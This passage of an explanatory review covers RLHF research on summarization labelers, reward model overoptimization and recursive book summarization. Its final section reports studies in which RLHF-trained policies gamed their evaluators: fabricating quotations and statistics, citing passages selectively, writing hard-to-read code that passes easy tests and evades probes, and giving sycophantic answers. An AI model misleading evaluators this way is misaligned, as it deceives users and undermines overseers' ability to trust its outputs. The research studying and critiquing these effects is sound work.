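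Agreement rates also suggested this. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. Labelers may have agreed more with each other than with the researchers because they shared a shortcut, such as checking for copied sentences, but the samples were small enough that the difference could be chance.

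The researchers missed the problem partly because they collected labels continuously, on the newest version of the model. By the time they identified a poor labeler, the reward model could already have been trained on that person's judgments. They also used the same pool of labelers to train the models and to evaluate them. They warned that success on such a test shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those labelers.

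### Closer work with labelers

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team switched to collecting comparisons in large batches. After each batch, it trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far, then trained a policy against that fixed reward model before collecting the next batch. This left time to check the labels.

New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and on some comparisons the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main task, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to say before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read it might miss. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. To measure agreement,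 the researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons from a common pool. They dismissed the weakest performers.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. There were only two summaries to choose from, so chance agreement was 50% and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. The 77% and 73% figures come from one subset of the data, in which the same small model generated both summaries. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

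Much of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself. In the OpenAI data, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found one pair of summaries on which 22 votes split 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 agreed. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a post whose summaries divided labelers, written by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

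The four weren't necessarily careless. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. Approval can therefore differ from correctness even when the labeler has read everything, because the labeler is also judging other qualities.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

The finished dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the feedback.

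Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the winner of each comparison from the two systems and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the larger feedback model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

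The human-written summaries were a modest standard. Reddit users had written them for their own posts, and labelers gave only 23% of them full marks on a seven-point scale, compared with 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries. The feedback models also scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage. The copying problem had gone too. By one measure of overlapping word pairs, the larger feedback model copied 46% of its text from the post, slightly less than its imitation-trained counterpart.

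Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Labelers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, which could have meant that the 2019 problem was back. In 20 of the 143 comparisons the researchers examined, labelers strongly favored the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. Because the researchers could also read the articles, they could establish that the labelers had mostly been right.

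The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of labelers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't afford to have labelers spend as many hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the gain might have come from having more careful human data of any kind.

The training method works outside OpenAI. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) was the first open reproduction of how the results improve with model size. It used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so it is stronger evidence that the method works than that people prefer the resulting summaries.

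### What the reward model learned

To find out what the reward model had learned, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

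The reward model was worse than people at recognizing improvements that made a summary shorter. It scored those edits higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When edits made a summary longer, the reward model and people both favored them about 89% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't usually asking for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised its score from the smaller reward model about two-thirds of the time. This is probably because most of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those ask for advice.

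A developer who picks the reward model that best predicts labelers' choices may pick one whose scores track factual consistency less closely. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI data. The one trained on a mix of easy and contested comparisons was the best at predicting labelers' choices on held-out comparisons. But its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with experts' ratings of factual consistency on a set of news summaries, while a reward model trained on the comparisons with the most agreement reached 0.75. The training sets were small, and the experts rated summaries of news rather than Reddit posts.

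Length bias is still a problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled one model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Rescaling the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still produced a large gain in quality. Other corrections have had side effects, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that recent reward models can overcorrect and penalize long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push the policy to exploit another, and cites two length corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

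### Optimizing too hard

A bias toward longer summaries does limited harm if the policy changes only a little. To see what happens when it changes a lot, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on about three-quarters of the final data. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the original summarizer and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers compared the results with the reward model's predictions.

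Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimization continued, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that people were less likely to choose summaries with higher scores.

The researchers published samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for their final models. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended by demanding a change of policy. A summary of a post about a lazy colleague used many of the same words, including the misspelling "postponees". Both summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts were about.

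Labelers didn't need expertise to reject these summaries, so they could show exactly where the reward model stopped being useful. If the policy had instead learned to write errors that labelers couldn't detect, their approval might have kept rising, and the policy would have appeared to be improving.

### How overoptimization scales

Mapping this effect in detail with human labels would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, whose labels counted as correct by definition. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and measured the gold score.

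They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the policy write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gains in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

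Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-$n$ with hypothetical values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero by $d = 5$. If a better proxy halves $\beta$ to 0.1, the peak moves to $d = 5$, where the gain is now 2.5 instead of zero.

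Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at the same distance from the original policy, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. That is mildly encouraging for supervising stronger models, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

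Developers can now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank with each round of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

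The rise and fall doesn't always happen. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-$n$. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that their analysis also allows for steady improvement or immediate decline under other conditions. If a proxy scores every answer one point too high, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing against it does no harm. Whether optimization does harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the answers that optimization selects.

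More comparisons allow more optimization, but the returns are poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain from $M$ comparisons when the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$. Constants aside, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises it by only about 40%. The formula fit their results well, although in several settings a plain logarithm fit about equally well.

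A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to judge creative writing. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up in which another model supplied the ratings was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing a reward model by its accuracy on old data, since training soon produces text unlike that data.

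Most of this research uses a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't detect when labelers choose answers that only appear to be what they want, because the "gold" model that replaces the labelers is right by definition.

### What short posts can test

The 2020 experiments settle the first question for short posts. Some 65,000 comparisons produced a reward model good enough to improve a policy substantially, if training stopped early enough. The researchers had independent reason to believe the improvement was real, because they could read the posts and check the labelers' judgments. The experiments provide little evidence about answers people can't check, since no labeler had to judge one.

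The usual reply is that this step had to come first, which fits Christiano's account of his motives. Gao and colleagues likewise described RLHF as a first step toward recursive reward modeling. There is a good case for this view, because someone who has help from a critique or a debate still has to make a choice, and developers still have to turn many such choices into a training signal without the policy exploiting the reward model. That was difficult, and the 2019 project failed at it on Reddit posts.

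The reply justifies doing the work, but it isn't evidence that the later steps would succeed. Some research on those steps could also start earlier. Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and others in which models answered questions better when debaters quoted passages from the source text. The 2020 project's reward models and batch training could carry over to harder tasks more easily than its quality control, which depended on researchers being able to read the posts.

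## Book summaries judged by people who had not read the book

OpenAI's labelers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, using judgments from labelers who hadn't read them. People who had read the books then rated the model's summaries. This was the first direct test, in this line of work, of the second question, whether a method helps people judge what they can't check unaided. It provides little evidence on the third question, because GPT-3 summarized worse than the people supervising it.

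### From passages to a whole book

The training books averaged over 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The researchers therefore used task decomposition. A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter breaks, and the model summarized each passage in up to 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This continued until only one summary was left. A typical book had about 200 passages and took four rounds of summarizing. The same model wrote the summaries in every round, and its input also included as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

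Training followed the 2020 method, except that labelers wrote the summaries that the model first learned to imitate. Labelers compared summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and, in the later rounds, whether a summary described larger themes or just listed events. Because longer summaries had an advantage in 2020, the researchers told labelers to judge how well each summary used its length, and found that length then had little effect on the ratings.

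Reading and summarizing a whole book took a labeler over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. The project used enough human time for about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and the same time would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. The gap would be smaller if each reader wrote or judged several summaries of the same book, but when the researchers asked for several, they found it difficult to get distinct ones.

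The project also helped answer whether comparisons are a good use of labelers' time, which the 2020 experiments had left open. On single passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well. Labelers also took an average of 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 per demonstration. These results are evidence on the first question, since labelers could read the passages in full.

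### What the labelers could see

Labelers judged each summary only against the text it summarized. In the first round, that text was a passage from the book, so the job was much like judging a summary of a Reddit post. In later rounds, the text was a series of summaries written by the model, which labelers treated as correct.

Recursive reward modeling is more demanding because the labeler would have to judge the higher summary against the book itself. The lower summaries would help, and the labeler could look up the original text when they were confusing or contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues found this approach appealing but put it off because GPT-3 could read so little text at once and the approach would have complicated their software and the labelers' task.

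An error in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows what the simpler version can miss. In one passage, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with only that passage could easily accept the summary. In the next round, the labeler would read that the character had received a proposal. Because a proposal is a major event in a novel, a summary that repeated it would look better than one that left it out, since it would cover more of the important events and match its input. Later rounds of training can therefore reward the model for passing on an error.

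Omissions build up too. Take a fact that belongs in the final summary, and suppose that each of the four rounds keeps it with a probability of 0.9. (This number is invented.) The fact then survives all four rounds with a probability of

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If each round of summarizing keeps 90% of the important facts in its input, about a third of them are lost after four rounds, even though each labeler sees a summary that seems good. To keep 90% over all four rounds, each round would have to keep about 97%. Labelers would find it hard to tell 97% from 90% in a summary a few sentences long.

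A book summary can lose important facts even when labelers judge every chapter summary correctly. A detail in chapter 2 of a mystery may matter only because of what the detective says in chapter 30. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, none of which deserves a place in a chapter summary. If labelers correctly prefer chapter summaries that leave those remarks out, the book summary loses one of the book's main themes.

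### What people who had read the books thought

For the final evaluation, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries scored no higher, but the model's average was well below the human average. The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. All six nonfiction books were among the eleven with the highest average ratings, perhaps because nonfiction more often states its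 main points outright. This is mildly encouraging for using models to summarize research.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the 175-billion-parameter model, which is the most favorable result for oversight. People who had read the books rated its summaries higher than those of a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Training on judgments by people who hadn't read the books had apparently improved the summaries. However, the reinforcement-learning models had trained on significantly more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those judgments.

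It's also unclear how much the judgments in later rounds contributed. The researchers trained some models only on the first part of each book's tree of tasks, where the model summarizes 10 to 13 passages and then combines those summaries into one. These models did about as well on whole books as models trained on every round. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers didn't have a good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug. One possible reason is that the input summaries got worse in later rounds, and labelers agreed less when the input was less coherent.

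Every step in this project was nearly the same task, summarizing a short text, so the results may not show that people can supervise only the easier steps of other tasks and rely on the model to apply what it learns to the harder ones. Wu and colleagues used a report on climate policy as an example of a task to split up. That report would need lists of options, estimates of their effects and an analysis of how countries cooperate, and skill at one of these might not carry over to another.

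Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries from any individual step, which is consistent with errors accumulating. Separately, the researchers checked whether the final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. They found 10 correct answers and another 12 that were partly correct or could be inferred. When they included the question in the instructions at every step, the number of correct answers rose to 29. The totals were low partly because many questions in the collection seemed to be paired with the wrong book. But the increase suggests that splitting a text loses less information when the model is told what to look for at each step.

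The study only partly answers the second question. It has an independent measure of quality, the ratings from people who read the books, but it doesn't report how often labelers who saw only summaries accepted false statements about a book, or whether the lower summaries reduced that rate. The task was also hard for labelers because the books were long, not because they were difficult to understand. Anyone fluent in English can follow most 600-token passages from a popular novel, but cutting a 600-token passage about battery electrolytes in half won't help someone who knows no chemistry judge it.

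### Checking the summaries claim by claim

Ratings out of seven don't show how much of a summary is true. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FABLES*. They recruited 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 books published in 2023 or 2024. Five language models summarized each book by the same kind of recursive merging, but without Wu and colleagues' training. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers decided whether the book supported each claim and gave quotations as evidence where they could.

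Wu and colleagues chose new books because models remember famous ones. When they gave GPT-3 a copy of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort. Newer models may even summarize some famous books better from memory than from the text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), model judges usually preferred the summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they often preferred the ones written from memory. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence that the method used to produce it works.

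The readers rated 91% of claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful to the book, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral, an open model. Most of the rest were partly right. One false claim was that a character's father pressed him to join the family business, when in the book the father bribes people to get his son the job he wants. Readers found fault with at least one claim in all but five summaries.

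Merging doesn't explain all of these errors. GPT-4 worked through the books in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in pieces of up to 100,000, yet their summaries were equally faithful. Claude 3 Opus had the largest pieces, up to 180,000 tokens, which is longer than most of the books, but it may have done better because it was a better model. Small models make mistakes even on short texts. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) gives faithfulness scores between 79% and 87% for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with no steady decline as the texts got longer.

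In their general comments, readers complained about omissions roughly as often as about errors. They noted important omissions in 52% of summaries by Claude 3 Opus and inaccuracies in 58%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 85% and 69%. The models that read the most text at once also gave too much weight to endings, whereas GPT-3 had concentrated on earlier material. *Attention Flows* (2026) found that model summaries of 150 novels still focused disproportionately on endings.

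All of this measures correctness, and Kim and colleagues had no second group judge the same claims without reading the books. But their analysis of the false claims suggests how such a group would have done. For half of them, no sentence in the book directly contradicted the claim, so a reader had to infer from the book that it was false.

### Models as checkers

The readers received $200 for checking five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. A company training on such judgments would want a cheaper method, and Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the checking. They used 723 claims about seven of the books, and 69 of the claims were false. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its input, had an F1 score of 0.58 out of a possible 1 on false claims. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that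 were flagged.

GPT-4 Turbo scored lower on false claims when given the quotations that readers had picked out as evidence (0.26) than when given the whole book (0.39). This is a problem for task decomposition, because even well-chosen passages were often not enough to judge a claim.

Newer models are better at telling accurate summaries from ones with errors, though still unreliable. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this on stretches of novels from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The score averages a model's accuracy on good summaries and its accuracy on bad ones, so guessing gets 50%. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. There were only 100 summaries at that length, so the top score could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. Most models did worse as the text got longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't. Stronger models have come out since these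 tests.

*LongNovel* also tested a method that cuts each summary into small pieces, compares each piece with the most relevant parts of the novel, and accepts the summary only if every piece passes. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83% but lowered that of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, from 68% to about chance. The paper attributes the drop to a weak checker's mistakes adding up, since each extra piece requires another decision.

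### Splitting books now that models can read them whole

Wu and colleagues had to split books because GPT-3 couldn't read them. Many current models can take in an entire novel, but developers still split long texts, because accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the tradeoff as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

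Here $\rho_{\text{sys}}$ is the whole system's score as a fraction of the ideal score. The first factor, $\rho_{\text{task}}$, is the fraction the system could still reach after the split if every part were done and combined perfectly. $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is the fraction of that score left when the real system combines perfect parts, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the fraction left after allowing for mistakes in the parts. None of the factors can exceed 1, so if the split alone lowers the score by 30%, better models can't raise the system above 70%. The invitation to dance is an example of loss from the split, because even a perfect reader of that one passage couldn't have known what was meant.

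How much splitting a task harms the result depends on what is reported from each part. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, asking for the two smallest numbers from each part always works. Asking for only the second-smallest from each part can fail, because the answer might be the smallest number in its part. Nobody can write a similarly reliable instruction for summarizing the parts of a mystery novel without knowing which details will matter.

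Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and found that splitting the input helped with summarization, question answering and finding numbers in lists. It didn't help with inferring the identity of characters in dialogue, which depends on connections across the whole text. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

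Letting the later rounds consult the original text, a remedy Wu and colleagues put off, does seem to reduce errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave Llama 3.1 key sentences from the source alongside the summaries it was merging. In a manual check of one novel, 72.7% of the resulting claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging and 60% when the model read the text in one go. Both merging figures fit a summary of 22 claims, which would make the difference three claims. Automatic comparisons with expert summaries of 194 books also showed a gain, but a smaller one. Replacing the summaries with source sentences made the results worse, because the model focused too much on minor details.

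Wu and colleagues also asked whether a model could learn to choose the split itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have since shown in *Recursive Language Models* that it can. Their system stores the text outside the model, which writes short programs to search it, cut it up and run further copies of a model on the pieces. On questions about pairs of entries in a 32,000-token list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly and 58 with this method, even though the list easily fit in its input. Repeatedly condensing the text also scored 0.1. Condensing works only if some early details can be dropped, and these questions needed nearly all of them.

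Task decomposition is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents recursive summarization as a way to handle large codebases. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) describes a question-answering system that summarizes books block by block. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how well the recursive approach works on new kinds of problems. But these systems split texts to make the model more accurate, and no person judges the pieces.

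Wu and colleagues' tree of summaries could also help people check the final summary. Someone who doubted a statement could trace it through the earlier rounds to the passage it came from. This works well for an isolated invented fact, but to check the marriage proposal, they would have had to keep reading past the passage. Tracing doesn't help with omissions, because a missing fact leaves no statement to trace.

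## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead

If evaluators accept too many wrong answers, RLHF can favor a persuasive policy over a more accurate one. Critics often go further and say that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. This could mean only that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead, that some trained models have learned to do so, or that standard RLHF reliably produces models that mislead. An experiment in which one model learned to mislead its evaluators would show that this can happen, but not that standard RLHF usually causes it.

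The charge matters mainly for the second question, whether the research helped people judge what they couldn't check unaided. If RLHF reliably taught models to mislead, it would have made such judgments harder.

### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect on two tasks with known correct answers, and gave evaluators little time to work out the answers themselves.

In the first task, a model answered questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The evaluator could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult programming problems. The evaluator had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.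 A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The 35 evaluators for the first task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten for the second were students with experience in Python. The researchers started with 45 people for the first task and 20 for the second, and dismissed those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Story evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

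The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was task-specific and was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, collected in an earlier debate experiment. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. There was too little human data for the programming task, so the researchers replaced the evaluator with a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. People's verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

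In all three setups, approval rose and correctness barely changed. The false positive rates in the table come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
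| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. About half of the story model's answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate should have raised approval by about 12 points on its own. Approval rose by only 6 points, which suggests that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers than before.

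Evaluators worked at least as hard when checking the trained model's output. Story evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people were not responsible for the increase.

### What the misleading answers looked like

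One question concerned open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model wrongly answered that redirecting funds to them would leave publishers with more money, and gave a vague argument. After RLHF, it gave the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the text, including a named study and an estimated benefit to the British economy of $1.7 billion a year. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

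The trained model also used real passages selectively. In one science-fiction story, the rulers of Earth are robots, but the model argued that they were aliens and cited fragments that seemed to support this. An evaluator found the evidence sufficient. Wrong answers were easier to catch before RLHF, when an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other.

After training, the model's incorrect programs had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the official tests, and the one written after passed 32.6%. The evaluator found the error in the first program by reading it. The second was too hard to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests for it, and the program passed them all.

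This is close to what training rewarded. Programs earned reward by passing easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and fully correct programs, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

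### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented their training pipeline as standard, whereas earlier studies had deliberately induced misleading behavior. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the pipeline was standard. They had set out to build on the experiment, but the story models they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

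The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model got none of the story, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but couldn't check them against the text.

Under the general reward model, the policy's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, both close to chance because each question had two options. The policy could hardly learn to be right more often, so training could mainly improve how convincing it sounded.

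Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy justify its answer before stating it. After these changes, accuracy with the general reward model rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They no longer saw reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task.

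They attribute the original reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, entirely to the missing text. One of their own runs contradicts this. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but there was no reward hacking even without the text. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the requirement to justify answers first may explain why accuracy stopped falling. If reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance, that would still be a case of what worried Wen and colleagues.

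The re-examination reran only one of the three setups, on a tight academic budget, and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong. Nobody measured the false positive rate, so it's unknown whether the model's wrong answers were more or less persuasive than before training.

For programming, Chandna and colleagues only inspected the setup, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. Even so, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the programming result.

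### The reply, and what is left of the claim

The original authors replied that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. They pointed to earlier debate experiments in which the judges hadn't seen the story either. They stood by the claim that the misleading behavior was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

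The argument about busy people has some force, but it doesn't fit the experiment well. A person with three minutes can search the text for a name or check one quotation, as the evaluators in this study could, so their verdicts would contain some information about correctness. A reward model without the text can't check anything. Judges in the earlier debate experiments had other help, such as software that marked whether quotations were genuine.

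Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentioned these features of the setup. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the beginning of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The re-examination doesn't dispute the finding that people with the text available accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to mislead people when its reward barely depends on correctness, even if nobody intends to teach it that. It is much weaker evidence about how often standard RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would normally give the policy the information it needs to do the task.

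The case most relevant to superhuman AI would give the whole story to the policy but not to the reward model. The policy could then be right without the reward reflecting it. Neither team tested this case, because Wen and colleagues withheld text from both models, and Chandna and colleagues either restored it to both or withheld it from both.

### Answers that agree with the user

Labelers can also reward sycophancy by preferring answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined comparisons that people had already made for training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more sycophantic.

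"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found that all five AI assistants it tested were sycophantic across four kinds of task. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't be its only source. As Wen and colleagues point out, the researchers explicitly told the model to deceive when they tested whether sycophantic answers could mislead people. That test therefore shows only what a model can do on request, and the study's preference data are the best evidence here that training on human approval creates an incentive for sycophancy.

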